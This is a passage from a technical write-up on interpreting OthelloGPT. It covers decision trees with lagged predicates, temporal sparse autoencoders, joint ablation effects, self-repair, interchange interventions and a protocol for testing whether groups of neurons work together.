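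Maar tested the hypothesis more widely on 64,000 games. Maar reduced the residual stream to the average stream plus the directions for *mine*, *yours* and *flipped*, then checked whether a linear probe on the attention layer's output gave the same colours as in the unaltered model. Excluding empty squares, the colours matched 81.8% of the time overall, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, time step and square. With only the *flipped* directions, they matched 76.8% of the time.

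These figures measure agreement with the model's own attention output, so they include cases where both readings are wrong about the board. With two possible colours, a random guess would also agree about half the time. The result for flips alone still means that a record of which discs flipped and when accounts for most of the agreement. Maar also found that the *flipped* direction has the largest effect on the colour the heads write, and that different heads cover different regions of the board. Maar considers the circuit a rough approximation of something more complicated, and the test left out the direction for a newly placed disc.

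Attention seems to remain important up to the last layer. Maar gave the final MLP only the output of that layer's heads and the residual stream from the end of layer 0, so what layers 1 to 6 had written at the current time step could reach it only through the heads. Over 1,024 games, the share of illegal top predictions rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%. But a head can also attend to its own time step, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the information came from earlier moves.

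### Giving a tree the history

The simplest way to let a tree use earlier time steps is to repeat the list of predicates for each step. With 320 predicates per step, the current step and the five before it give 1,920. A greedy tree of depth 4 can handle this easily, since it compares at most 15 × 1,920 = 28,800 splits per neuron. Testing all pairs of predicates for the first two levels, to handle XOR, would mean testing about 1.84 million pairs instead of 51,040.

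Half of the 1,920 predicates are redundant. Anyone who knows the current board, the last move and the discs it flipped can undo the move and recover the board before it. Recovering the board before that also requires the previous move and its flips, and so on. Six time steps therefore require only 960 predicates, with 320 for the current step and 5 × 128 for the earlier moves and flips. The earlier boards add no information, but they let a tree test in one split what would otherwise take several.

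Lagged flips suit the Previous Color Circuit well. To predict what the attention heads write about D3, a tree could first test whether the previous move flipped D3 and, if so, predict *mine*. If not, it could test the move before that and predict *yours* if that move flipped D3, and so on back through the game. The latest flip would then determine the prediction, instead of the weighted vote. Each further move back takes one more level, so a tree of depth 4 could check only four moves, whereas Maar thinks the circuit uses about ten. A predicate such as "an odd number of moves has passed since the last flip of D3" would cover any distance in one test.

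Lagged predicates can also make a neuron seem to depend on history when it doesn't. Most discs keep their colour from one move to the next, so the colour of D3 two moves ago is nearly as good a predictor as its colour now. A greedy tree may pick the older fact because it fits the training games slightly better by chance. Before accepting a time-coupled rule, we should check that adding lagged predicates clearly improves predictions of the neuron on new games, especially in positions where the old and current facts disagree.

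Zhang included a limited set of predicates about the game's history. Some gave the squares of up to six recent moves, but not the earlier boards or flips. Others were conditions such as "nobody has played square 16 yet", and these gave some of the cleanest rules in the thesis. For example, one SAE unit in layer 2 is active for 26 time steps until someone plays square 16, and a single predicate predicts its activity with an F1 of 1.000.

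The model uses these units. When Zhang set the unit for square 16 to zero, the probability of a move there fell by more than 90% at each of the 14 time steps where the move was legal. A transcoder unit in layer 0 has the same role for square 19, and removing it at a single time step lowered that move's probability from 40.5% to 21.4%. Zhang ran all of the interventions on one game. Like the unit for square 8, these units only detect an empty square, so they are not evidence that a tree needs information from earlier time steps.

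Zhang did not compare trees with and without the history predicates, so we don't know how much those predicates contributed. Neither a tree nor a forest explained some units, even though both could use the last six moves. But those moves do not directly show who owned a disc at an earlier time step. More informative predicates would record, for example, who placed the disc on D3 or how often it has flipped since. Together these two facts determine the disc's current colour, and neither is visible on the board.

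One could also change the target and fit a tree to the difference between a neuron's activations at two successive time steps. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two activations and both have the same variance, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_t - a_{t-1}) = 2(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$$

With *ρ* = 0.9, the differences have only a fifth of the original variance. If a tree for the activation itself has an R² of 0.9 and its errors at the two time steps are independent, the errors in the difference add up to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 of the original variance, which equals the variance of the differences. The tree's R² for the changes would then be 0, although it predicts the activation itself well. This would be a concern for neurons that change slowly, such as the clock neurons. For neurons that respond to *mine* or *yours*, one should compare time steps two moves apart, because these labels swap with every move.

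Cao and colleagues built a set of positions that would suit a test of such trees. They paired each of 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc with another legal move from the same position that doesn't flip that disc. The layer 5 probe's score for *mine* minus *yours* on that disc differed by an average of 13.98 logits between the two resulting positions. Both branches share the same history before the move, so a tree for changes should predict the difference from the flip.

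A more ambitious extension would use the model's earlier internal states as predicates. Let *b* stand for the probe readings of the residual stream that enters layer *l*. A tree *T* for a neuron in that layer could then predict

$$\hat a_t^{\,l} = T\bigl(b_t^{\,l},\, b_{t-1}^{\,l},\, \dots,\, b_{t-k}^{\,l}\bigr)$$

Such a tree could show that L1N1411 depends on a flip that layer 0 recorded three moves ago, even if the record was wrong. Trees for the layer below could then explain those readings, and so on down to the moves. A neuron's activation at the previous time step can't influence its current one, because the heads in layer *l* read the stream before that layer's MLP has written to it. A tree given that earlier activation would probably predict well, but it would be fitting a correlation that isn't causal. A chain of trees would also pass errors upwards, since each tree would work from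 the imperfect predictions of those below.

| Extension | What has been tried |
|---|---|
| Recent moves as predicates | Zhang, for dictionary units on a 6×6 board |
| "Not yet played" predicates | Zhang, but equivalent to "empty" outside the centre |
| Earlier boards and flips as predicates | No published test found |
| Changes in activation as the target | No published test found |
| Probe readings as predicates | Singh and colleagues, for the current time step only |

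### Changes between time steps and illegal moves

Cao and colleagues studied changes over time without trees, by asking whether an illegal move disturbs the path that the activations take through a game. If *z* is the residual stream after layer 5, the step length at move *t* is

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

They compared each step with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* for the same move number in 2,000 legal games, and reversed the sign so that unusually short steps score high:

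$$g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The final score for a move is the average of *g* over that step and the next three, minus the average over the previous four steps, times a constant. The score is high if the steps become shorter from that move on. The method needs no labelled examples of illegal moves.

Cao and colleagues report how well step length separates illegal moves from legal ones as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was about 0.68 for all illegal moves, 0.76 for moves to an empty square that capture nothing, and 0.60 for moves to an occupied square. When they measured step length between the unit activations of an SAE instead, the best of eight types reached about 0.75 for all illegal moves. Choosing the best of eight on the same games may have inflated that figure slightly.

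It is unclear why the steps become shorter. The model might have less to update, since a move that captures nothing changes only one square, while a legal move changes at least two. By that reasoning, a move to an occupied square should change even less and be the easiest to detect, but it was the hardest. The test games may also contribute, because Cao and colleagues replaced one move in a real game and kept the later moves, which no longer fit the board. These moves can affect the score, which includes the three steps after the illegal move.

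The distributions for legal and illegal moves overlap a lot. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the method flagged 66% of the illegal moves and 32% of the legal ones. Cao and colleagues describe the link between step length and legality as a correlation, and they leave it to later work to test whether editing the activations changes the predictions.

They also trained an ordinary linear probe to distinguish legal from illegal moves using the activations at one time step, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probe learned from labelled examples. Still, the result means that the residual stream right after a move already contains much of the information about whether the move fitted the earlier board, because the heads and MLPs have already compared the two time steps. A tree for a later neuron may therefore need only one extra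 predicate, "the last move was illegal", even though the fact depends on two time steps. That predicate would never be true in the games the trees were fitted to, which contain only legal moves.

### Temporal dictionaries for language models

Nobody has a list of board facts to repeat for each time step in natural language, so researchers have tried to build time into the dictionaries. An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that training an SAE this way amounts to assuming that the features present at different tokens are independent, and that their number per token stays roughly the same throughout a text.

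Neither assumption fits the activations of the two language models they examined. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew as the text went on, and up to 80% of the variance at one token lay in the space spanned by the 500 tokens before it. Some of this overlap would arise by chance, but far less than 80%. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a random vector.

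Lubana and colleagues therefore split the activation into two parts, in a method they call Temporal Feature Analysis and which Cao and colleagues refer to as temporal SAEs:

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$$

Both parts use the same dictionary *D*. An attention layer computes the predictable part *z*ₚ as a weighted average of its encodings of earlier tokens. An SAE then encodes the remainder with a few active units, which form the novel part *z*ₙ. Only the novel part has to be sparse and is assumed to be independent over time. "Predictable" is slightly misleading, because the weights of the average depend partly on the current activation. The method finds what the current token has in common with earlier ones, which is easier than forecasting it.

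On Gemma-2-2B, the split dictionary explained 73–79% of the variance in activations on three kinds of text, nearly the same as the best ordinary SAE. The predictable part made up about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11–17% of the variance by itself, compared with 64–66% for the novel part. The predictable part is a large, slowly changing background, and most of the differences between tokens come from the novel part.

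In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, the predictable part was much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Ordinary SAEs showed little similarity even within an event. In 1,000 chat conversations, the predictable part also separated the user's words from the assistant's. Part of this may follow from the method, because a weighted average of earlier tokens tends to change slowly and tokens from the same event are closer together in the text.

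Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. Lubana and colleagues compared the codes for the subject, verb and object with those in unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the predictable codes hardly changed, while those between the SAE codes changed a lot. The researchers take this as a sign that the predictable part reflects the correct reading of the sentence.

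The best evidence that the model uses the predictable part comes from an artificial task. Lubana and colleagues placed ordinary words on the nodes of a small graph and gave the model the list of words visited in a 500-step random walk. The model learned from the list which words could follow each other, and the layout of the graph appeared clearly only in the predictable part. In the predictable part, replacing the last word's code with another node's changed the next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine nodes. The same edit failed with the novel part and with ordinary SAEs. The result is modest, and Lubana and colleagues say that larger tests of this kind are needed. The method also worked less well in a late layer of Llama, where the predictable part no longer dominated.

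Other work uses similar names for different ideas. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep an ordinary SAE but train a fifth of its units to have similar activations at neighbouring tokens. On Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B, probes identified a text's topic more accurately from this SAE than from the usual types, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) questions whether activations should be similar at neighbouring tokens, because units for a concept often become active at scattered points in a text. Its SAEs are instead trained on the average activation over a whole span.

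It would be an especially poor assumption for OthelloGPT that features change smoothly between neighbouring time steps. A unit for "D3 is *mine*" switches off after the next move even if the disc stays the same, because the other player is then about to move. Bhalla and colleagues also tried pairing each token with a random earlier one, but in Othello that would mix pairs where the same player is about to move with pairs where the players differ. A version for Othello would have to pair time steps two moves apart.

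*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closest to testing lagged predicates in language models. After an SAE unit has been active, the activations at later tokens still point partly in its direction, and this effect fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. Adding a contribution from units active some tokens earlier improved the reconstruction of the current activation, but not when the past activations came from shuffled documents. Past units therefore contain information about the current activation that the current units lack, though this doesn't establish that any neuron uses it.

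A tree could take a unit of the novel part as its target, just as it would an ordinary SAE unit. The predictable part is harder to use because many of its units are active at once, so someone would first have to choose directions in it. OthelloGPT would be a good model to try this on, since the board supplies those directions. If Maar's account is right, the predictable part in an early layer should contain D3's colour from before the latest move, and the novel part should contain the move and its captures. No one seems to have published results for temporal dictionaries on OthelloGPT.

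## Testing whether neurons work jointly

The extensions so far give an explanation more freedom, which can improve the fit even if the neurons have nothing to do with each other. One MLP layer of OthelloGPT also offers a huge choice of pairs and triples:

$$\binom{2048}{2} = 2{,}096{,}128, \qquad \binom{2048}{3} = 1{,}429{,}559{,}296$$

There are about 3.5 × 10²⁶ groups of ten neurons. If a test wrongly accepts one unrelated pair in a thousand, testing every pair will produce about 2,100 false discoveries.

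Choosing weights increases the risk of the chance fits mentioned earlier. If we fit a weighted sum of *k* neurons to an unrelated fact, using *n* independent positions, the expected R² on those positions is about *k*/(*n* − 1) instead of 0. With all 2,048 neurons and 20,000 positions, that is about 0.10, and none of it carries over to new games. Positions from the same game resemble each other, so the real figure would be higher.

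### Comparing a group with its members

One sign that neurons work jointly is that removing them together has a different effect from removing them one by one. Let ℓ(*S*) be the loss from ablating a group *S*, for example the fall in the logit of a legal move. The joint effect is

$$J(S) = \ell(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \ell(\{i\})$$

Here are three invented pairs of neurons:

| Pair | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | *J* |
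|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both needed | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

In the redundant pair, a later neuron fires if it gets a signal from either A or B, so only removing both does any harm. In the additive pair, each neuron contributes independently of the other. In the last pair, the later neuron needs both signals, so removing either neuron does as much harm as removing both. A search for only positive joint effects would miss this pair, even though its neurons depend on each other completely.

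Testing pairs can also miss larger groups. If three neurons are copies and any one of them is sufficient, every pair has a joint effect of 0, and the loss appears only when all three are removed. This is a concern in OthelloGPT, where many neurons detect the same board patterns. Testing only groups of neurons whose decision trees have similar rules takes less compute, since twenty such neurons form only 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

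The result depends on how one measures the loss. Suppose a position has one legal move with a probability of 98.2% (odds of *e*⁴ to 1), and A and B each add 2 to its logit. Removing either neuron lowers the logit by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4, so *J* is 0. The usual training loss, minus the logarithm of the probability, rises by 0.109 when either neuron is removed and by 0.675 when both are, so *J* is 0.457. Logits are the safer scale because the neurons are purely additive, and the apparent joint effect comes from converting logits to probabilities.

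Even on that scale, the joint effect of neurons in one layer depends on later components. The neurons' outputs are added together, and none is an input to another neuron in the layer. If later components did not respond to the change, *J* would be 0 for every group in the layer. A nonzero *J* therefore means that something later responds differently to the group than to its members individually.

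Lin and colleagues ablated pattern neurons one at a time, and Singh and colleagues ablated them in groups. But they measured different things, so one can't compute a joint effect from their results.

### When later layers compensate

Later layers may also make up for the missing component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and later layers can react.

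For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. After McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had never been trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so dropout can't explain these responses.

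An ablation that leaves the output unchanged can have more than one explanation, as a small example by McGrath and colleagues shows. Suppose a component outputs *x*, which normally equals *u*, and a later component adds *f*, so that the final output is *y* = *x* + *f*. If *f* is always −*x*, then *y* is always 0. If *f* is 0 when *x* equals *u*, and *u* when *x* is ablated to 0, then *y* is *u* with or without the ablation. Ablating *x* doesn't change *y* in either case, but the later component cancels *x* in the first case and replaces it when it is missing in the second.

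Self-repair can also produce a joint effect between components that don't normally work together. Suppose A adds 1 to a logit, and a later component B adds 0.7 only when A is missing. Ablating A lowers the logit by 0.3, ablating B doesn't change it, and ablating both lowers it by 1, so *J* is 0.7. This looks like redundancy, although B contributes nothing in an ordinary run. To distinguish the two, one can check whether B's own contribution grows when A is removed, as a backup's would and a copy's would not.

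Self-repair is less regular for smaller components. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of the lost direct effect that the rest of the model restores. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

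Part of the repair, possibly 30%, requires no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, these models divide the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number *S′* and everything else in the stream counts for more. If the head's direct effect changes by ΔDE, the logit changes by

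$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

For example, if the logit is 10, ΔDE is −0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Zeroing a head's output can distort the scale especially strongly. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. Replacing activations with their average or with values from other inputs is usually safer for measuring joint effects.

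Later layers also counteract earlier ones even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven language model families, neighbouring layers wrote partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the later layer removes about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. The effect developed during training, and later layers adjusted how strongly they corrected the previous layer based on its output. Part of what a neuron writes can therefore be removed before the end of the network. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this pattern, so it may not apply to OthelloGPT.

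### Swapping a value instead of removing it

An ablation can show that the model needs a group of neurons, but not which fact the group represents. An interchange intervention tests this more directly by running the model on a base input while replacing part of its activations with those from a source input. If the replaced part represents a certain fact, the model should behave as if only that fact in the base input had changed to match the source input.

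Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "*p* AND *q*", where true is 1 and false is 0:

$$h_1 = p\cos 20° - q\sin 20°, \qquad h_2 = p\sin 20° + q\cos 20°$$

$$O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The network answers "true" if *O* is above 0, and it is right in all four cases. We can test whether the neuron *h*₁ represents *p* by using a base input where *p* is 0 and *q* is 1, and a source input where both are 1. If *h*₁ represented *p*, copying its value from the source would change the answer to "true". The copy raises *h*₁ from −0.34 to 0.60, but *h*₂ stays at 0.94, so *O* is −0.26 and the answer is still "false".

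Rotating the two activations back by 20° recovers *p* and *q* exactly. Swapping the first rotated coordinate and then undoing the rotation makes *O* 0.08 and the answer "true". So the network represents *p* as a direction across both neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations by gradient descent. A researcher first proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables, and DAS searches for subspaces in which swaps change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted result. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on four items *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* to decide whether "*w* equals *x*" and "*y* equals *z*" have the same truth value. DAS found subspaces for these two equalities with 100% accuracy.

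A subspace with a perfect score can still be interpreted in different ways. In a second task, a language model judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. DAS again reached 100%, this time for a variable that represents whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues found that the subspace contained separate representations of the two words, so it stored the information needed to work out the relation rather than the relation itself.

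For OthelloGPT, the proposed variable could come from a tree's rule. Suppose a group of neurons seems to represent "the diagonal makes D1 legal". One could swap the values along the corresponding direction between a game where this is true and one where it isn't. The model's prediction for D1 should then match the game the new value came from, to the extent that the prediction depends on the diagonal. Predictions that don't depend on the diagonal should stay the same. DAS requires a manual search for the number of dimensions to swap, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it.

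### Directions that the model does not normally use

A swap can change the output in the expected way even though the model never uses the direction in question. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this happens. If *a*_A and *a*_B are the activations for a source A and a base B, swapping along a direction *v* of length 1 gives

$$a_B^{\mathrm{patched}} = a_B + \bigl(v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B\bigr)\,v$$

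An MLP might have two activations, one disconnected and one dormant. The disconnected one is 2 for input A and 0 for input B, but no later component uses it. The dormant one is 0 for both inputs, though it would change the output if it were active. Neither normally affects how the model distinguishes A from B.

Swapping along the diagonal *v* = (1, 1)/√2 changes the base's activations to (1, 1), because the source has a value of √2 along *v* and the base has 0. The swap uses the difference in the disconnected activation to switch on the dormant one, which changes the output. The intervention therefore creates the representation it seems to reveal.

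MLPs have many disconnected directions, meaning directions in their activations that don't affect the output. In OthelloGPT, each MLP turns 2,048 activations into 512 output numbers, so at least 1,536 dimensions of its activations are disconnected. DAS searches for directions that change the output when swapped, and a mixture of disconnected and dormant directions meets that criterion.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a task where a language model completes a sentence with the right name. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little to the task. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses this direction. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the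 illusion.

One simple check is to remove the disconnected part of *v* and swap along what is left. In the example that leaves (0, 1), and the two inputs do not differ along it, so the swap does nothing. Another is to swap all of the layer's activations at once. In the example that gives (2, 0), and the output again stays the same. This second check is less conclusive in a real model, because later layers may compensate for the larger change.

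### Zhang's interventions

Zhang tried both swaps and ablations on the dictionary units of the 6×6 model, where squares are numbered 0 to 35. The clearest result is a swap in layer 0. One transcoder unit is active when the last move was square 32, and another when it was square 18. At a time step where the last move was 32, Zhang exchanged the two units' activations. The total probability of the two moves that were legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move that would have been legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. This is the expected result if these units carry information about the last move to later layers.

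The test of a larger group gave a less clear result. At another time step, the opponent had a disc on square 8. Zhang zeroed nine layer 4 units whose rules concern this square, to make the model act as if the disc were not the opponent's. If it were not, square 6 would become a legal move, and squares 2 and 3 would no longer be legal.

| Units set to zero | Probability of square 6 | Probability of squares 2 and 3 |
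|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 25.68% |
| Nine related units | 7.37% | 21.84% |
| Three units | 5.55% | 17.48% |
| One unrelated unit | 0.02% | 26.01% |

The same edit in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect, with square 6 at 0.07% and 0.01%. Zhang suggests that later layers may have restored the information, or that other units in those layers also carry it.

Square 6 became hundreds of times as likely, but the edit did not fully change the model's representation of the board. With nine units removed, squares 2 and 3 still had 85% of their original probability, although they should have become illegal. They lost more probability when Zhang removed only three units. For square 6, removing three units raised the log-odds by 5.7 and removing nine raised them by 6.0, so the other six added only 0.3 if the nine include the three.

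This could mean that a few units cause most of the effect, or that some of the nine are redundant. Zhang did not remove the nine units one by one, so the joint effect is unknown. The control is also weak, because Zhang removed only one unrelated unit. Removing nine random units active at the same time step would be a fairer comparison.

Similar edits to SAE units varied in effect. For square 20, removing ten units raised the probability of the moves that should become legal from 19.98% to 34.06%. The same kind of test raised it from 1.06% to 21.76% for square 14 and from 1.49% to 4.86% for square 8. Like Zhang's other interventions, these are case studies from a single game.

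### Floors and ceilings

To judge a score, one needs to know what a trivial explanation would achieve and what a perfect one could. *How High Is 0.6?* proposes measuring both for probes. The floor is the score that a decoder gets from simple information about the input, without looking inside the model. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The probe's result is then the share of the gap it covers:

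$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The floor depends on what information the decoder gets. The most informative input is the record of placed discs mentioned earlier, a board on which no disc is ever flipped. This test uses the best of several decoders on that record, instead of only a linear one.

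| Information used | Accuracy for black, white, empty | Accuracy for *mine*, *yours*, *empty* |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| OthelloGPT's activations, linear probe | 0.74 | 0.99 |

With the no-flip board as the baseline, the linear probe for *mine* and *yours* covers 92% of the gap. The linear probe for colours gets −30%, which is worse than the baseline. A nonlinear probe for colours covers only 45% of the gap, despite an accuracy of 0.89. A baseline that roughly approximated flips would be more accurate and so lower all of these shares.

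The share becomes unstable when the gap is small. In another test, a published probe for a chatbot user's level of education was right 96% of the time. Predictions from the conversation's wording alone were right 97% of the time, so a difference of about one percentage point produced a share of −24%. Comparing the raw scores is better in such cases. The method also does not test whether the model uses the information, so it can't replace interventions.

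The same idea applies to trees fitted to groups of neurons. Suppose a tree predicts the best direction in a group of ten neurons with an R² of 0.75. If the same procedure reaches 0.60 for random groups, and missing predicates limit any tree to 0.95, the group covers (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 43% of the gap between the random baseline and the maximum. The raw score would pass the usual cut-off of 0.7, but random groups would reach most of it.

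### A protocol for OthelloGPT

A fair test of a proposed group of ten neurons could go as follows:

1. Choose the group, its directions and its tree using one set of games, and compute all scores on other games.
2. Compare rules of equal length. A tree of depth 4 can ask 15 questions, so ten separate trees can ask 150. The joint tree should have the same total budget, and each predicate in a weighted sum should count towards it.
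3. Repeat the fitting for 999 random groups of ten neurons from the same layer that fire about as often. If the proposed group was the best result of a search, repeat the whole search on scrambled data, for example by pairing each activation with the board from another game at the same move number. The group should then beat the best result from each of these searches.
4. Ablate the neurons one by one and together, using average activations or activations from other games, and compute *J* from the logits. Record whether later components change their contributions.
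5. Replace all ten activations at once with the joint tree's predictions, and compare the loss with that from separate trees and from average activations.

Singh and colleagues ran a replacement test similar to the last step, but with a separate tree for each neuron. Suppose that replacing activations with their averages raises the loss by 0.20, using separate trees raises it by 0.08, and using the joint tree raises it by 0.05. The joint tree recovers 75% of the 0.20 increase, compared with 60% for the separate trees. The random groups show whether a difference of this size could arise by chance.

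A variation on the last step tests whether the tree has missed a relation between the neurons. The first version replaces all ten activations at each position with those from another position in the same leaf of the joint tree. The second version also draws replacements from that leaf, but uses a different position for each neuron. Each neuron has the same range of values in both versions, but only the first preserves how the neurons vary together. If the loss is clearly higher in the second version, the model depends on a relation within the group that the tree does not describe.
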